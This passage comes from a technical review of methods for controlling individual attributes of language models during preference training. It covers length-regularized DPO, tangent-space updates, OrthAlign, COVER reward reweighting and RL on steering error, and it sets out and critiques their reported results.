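where |y| is the number of tokens and α sets the strength of the correction. Park and colleagues derived it by subtracting α|y| from the reward in the reinforcement learning problem that DPO solves.

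The extra term makes the policy learn more from pairs in which raters chose the shorter response than from pairs in which they chose the longer one. At the start of training, m is zero, so every pair in ordinary DPO has the same influence on m, with a factor of σ(0) = 0.5. With the extra term and α = 0.01, the factor is σ(−1) = 0.27 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and σ(1) = 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

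Park and colleagues tested the loss with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Ordinary DPO amplified this small difference, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data. The regularized policies' answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's. At the same β, their win rates as judged by GPT-4 were slightly higher than ordinary DPO's on dialogue and slightly lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant.

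Raising β in ordinary DPO can shorten answers because it keeps the whole policy near its starting point. Length-regularized policies with a lower β produced answers of the same average length, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. Penalizing only length therefore allowed more improvement in other respects than limiting how much the whole policy could change.

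These results cover length and overall preference, so they don't show whether the penalty also changed confidence or accuracy, as the large length penalty did in the GRPO experiment on bias substitution.

### Keeping parameter updates apart

Another group of methods learns a separate parameter update for each attribute. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trained one update on helpfulness preferences and another on verbosity preferences. The user then chooses how much of each to add to the original parameters θ₀:

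θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ_help + λ₂τ_verb

Adding updates from separate training runs can have unexpected results because each one changes the effect of the other. Erdogan therefore trained with a linear approximation of the model:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ

The matrix J(x) holds the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. In this approximation, the effects of the two updates on the model's raw outputs add up. This prevents interactions between the updates but not leakage. If the helpfulness update makes answers longer on its own, it still has that effect when added to another update.

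Erdogan tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B and compared it with adding ordinary DPO updates. A reward model scored the answers to 100 prompts. In the table, λ₁ is 1 throughout, and lower verbosity is better:

| λ₂ | Helpfulness, ordinary | Verbosity, ordinary | Helpfulness, linearized | Verbosity, linearized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3 | 49.5 | 51.8 | 55.1 |
| 1 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 56.6 | 59.7 |
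| 2 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 12.0 | 51.7 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 33.1 | 10.0 | 44.7 | 20.6 |

With the linearized method, raising λ₂ from 0 to 3 cut verbosity by 18 points and left helpfulness almost unchanged. The two scores did not move independently over that range, since both rose at first and then fell. The linearized method still had a better trade-off than the ordinary updates, with a helpfulness of 46.6 compared with 39.2 at a verbosity of about 24.

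The figures are not very reliable. Erdogan lists the ordinary helpfulness update on its own three times, with helpfulness scores of 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3, even though the model generated its answers without random sampling.

The helpfulness and verbosity updates were nearly perpendicular in most layers under both methods, and Erdogan takes the linearized method's lower cosines as a sign of cleaner separation. But with so many parameters, unrelated updates would also be nearly perpendicular. The ordinary updates had cosines near zero too, and they still lost much of their helpfulness when combined.

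#### Protecting what the model learned first

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains attributes one after another and restricts each new update to directions that should not disturb the earlier ones. After training for harmlessness, it decomposes the change in the model's weights to find the directions that mattered most, then projects the next attribute's update onto directions that had little effect on harmlessness.

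If the gradient of the safety score lies within the protected directions, an update perpendicular to those directions has no first-order effect on safety, but a large update can still lower it. Suppose safety equals x − y² and the current parameters have y = 0. The gradient points along x, so a change in y is perpendicular to it. Raising y to 0.1 lowers safety by 0.01, but raising it to 2 lowers safety by 4.

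Lin and colleagues bound this second-order effect in terms of the size of the update and the curvature outside the protected directions. Their published bound limits how much the safety score can rise, because they assume that the score curves upward. After safety training, the score is probably near a maximum and curves downward, in which case the same expression would limit how much it can fall.

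They also point out that a direction with little influence now can become important once training changes the weights along it. Their method therefore tests how many directions it can let the new update use before a safety reward changes by more than a set tolerance.

The results for Llama 3, trained on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness with HelpSteer2 data, were as follows:

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
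|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 |

OrthAlign scored 39 points higher than ordinary DPO on harmlessness and 4 points lower on helpfulness. In a separate experiment with only these two attributes, adding the projection to DPO raised harmlessness from 71.2 to 93.8 and helpfulness from 60.2 to 65.7.

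Raising the number of open directions from 12 to 26 lowered harmlessness from 93.8% to 81.3%, while the helpfulness win rate stayed between 63.6% and 65.8% with 14 or more. Opening the extra directions reduced safety with no clear gain in helpfulness, even though they were all perpendicular to the ones that Lin and colleagues considered important for safety.

### Changing the reward weights during training

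COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang developed from the covariance law, adjusts how much each reward counts while the policy is training. For every prompt, it measures the covariance between a reward and the strength with which the current update favors or disfavors each sampled response. It averages this over prompts and recent steps. If the average c̄ for a reward falls below a target c*, COVER raises that reward's weight:

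new weight = old weight × exp(η · max(0, c* − c̄))

With a target of 0.40, an average of 0.10 and η = 0.1, the weight grows by about 3% in one step. A weight never decreases, but its share of the total falls when another weight grows.

On competition math, Lu and Jiang had found that accuracy fell from its peak while clarity and conciseness improved. They tried several targets for accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with three training runs each:

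| Target for accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

The highest target reduced the drop by about a third, and conciseness ended at 0.859 instead of 0.959. The measured covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached targets of 0.20 or more. In those runs, COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, and with the highest target that weight grew to 74% of the total. This is close to a schedule that steadily gives accuracy more weight. The one target within the normal range, 0.15, did not help.

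COVER both reduced and delayed the loss of accuracy. Accuracy began to fall right after step 30 with equal weights, but only after about step 100 with the highest target. On short Python programs, the drop in the pass rate shrank from 0.141 to 0.090, again with some loss of conciseness. On grade-school math, where accuracy had not declined, COVER made little difference, with accuracy ending at 0.830, compared with 0.848 for equal weights.

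Adjusting the weights did not prevent the collapse of the news summaries, which the covariance had failed to predict. Gradual adjustments work best when the decline is also gradual. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 both reliably reduced the drop and ended above equal weights, so a developer would have to tune the target for each model.

### Training directly on steering error

Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite text to requested levels of reading difficulty and formality. In the methods described so far, a request instead expresses a score to imitate, a preference or a trade-off. Each training request changed one attribute and kept the other fixed. The reward was the negative squared distance between the target and the rewrite, so the model lost reward both for missing the requested change and for moving the other attribute. The researchers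 also gave more weight to source texts with unusual combinations of the two attributes.

They tested the model on 1,024 requests about new texts, and tried rewarding only one component of the error at a time:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
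| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

All figures are averages, and zero is best. Training on the full error more than halved the steering error and beat choosing the best of 128 attempts. Nearly all of the improvement came from making the requested change more accurately. The share of movement off the requested direction rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's running text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but that is the figure for the best of 128 attempts.)

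The comparison favors the original model because its average includes 135 copies of the source text, which count as zero. Without them, its average would be 0.147 × 1,024 / 889, or about 0.169. Among texts that the models changed, orthogonality fell from 0.169 to 0.160, a small improvement compared with the one in steering error.

#### Why rewarding orthogonality alone fails

The policy trained only on orthogonality had the lowest score on that measure and the worst steering error. An unchanged copy and a change in exactly the wrong direction both get a perfect score, so the requested change earns no more reward than either.

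Copying the source would have produced a miscalibration of 1, so the policy, which averaged 1.463, did worse than copying and must often have moved the wrong way or gone far past the target. Training the policy only to reduce miscalibration left it free to change formality while it adjusted reading difficulty, and orthogonality rose to 0.366. The full steering error penalizes both missing the target and changing other attributes.

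#### Requests for two changes at once

Chang and colleagues also tested requests that named both attributes, although the model had trained only on requests that named one. Before training, the model did better when the two were to move together, as they usually do in ordinary text, than when they were to move in opposite directions. Training almost removed this gap:

| Requested changes | Orthogonality before training | Orthogonality after training |
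|---|---|---|
| In the same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| In opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.005 |

The gap between ordinary and unusual requests narrowed mainly because the model got worse on ordinary ones, by 0.106, while improving by only 0.013 on unusual ones. Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the model controls the attributes more independently. They may be partly right, since the model no longer depends on the usual pattern. These figures don't measure leakage directly, because the user asked for both attributes to change and the sideways movement reflects changes in the wrong proportions.

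### What the methods need

The methods differ in the scores they need, in how they find examples of unusual attribute combinations, and in their cost:

| Method | Scores or labels | Source of unusual combinations | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Every controlled attribute of every training response | Existing data | A model to predict labels |
| Controllable Preference Optimization | Ratings of every attribute in the score | Existing data | A second training stage |
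| Directional Preference Alignment | A reward for every attribute | The policy's own samples | 80 responses per prompt in each round |
| Length-regularized DPO | Preference pairs and token counts | Pairs in which raters preferred the shorter response | Almost none |
| Tangent-space DPO | Separate preference pairs for each attribute | Adding separate updates | 3.5 hours of training per attribute instead of 2.5 |
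| OrthAlign | Separate preference data for each attribute | Existing data | Matrix decompositions and tests of how many directions to open |
| COVER | A reward for every attribute | The policy's own samples | Negligible |
| Training on steering error | An exact score for every attribute | The policy's own samples | A reinforcement learning run |

The most basic limit is the need for labels. To hold an attribute such as formality, confidence or flattery constant, a developer has to measure it. Length is easy to count, but most other attributes require human ratings or a model's predictions, and raters and models often conflate attributes.

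The need for unusual combinations depends on the pair of attributes. If HelpSteer's scores were normally distributed, their correlations would imply that about 21% of responses are above average in helpfulness but below average in verbosity, and only about 9% are above average in helpfulness but below average in correctness. Learning to write helpful, concise answers from existing data should therefore be easier than learning to separate helpfulness from correctness. More extreme combinations would be much rarer for both pairs.

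Sampling from the policy can supply attribute combinations that the data lack, but only if the policy sometimes produces them. If one response in 750 has the right combination, 16 attempts will include one about 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make such responses more likely with each update, and the developer does this training once. Choosing the best of 128 attempts requires no training, but the operator has to generate and score all 128 for every request.
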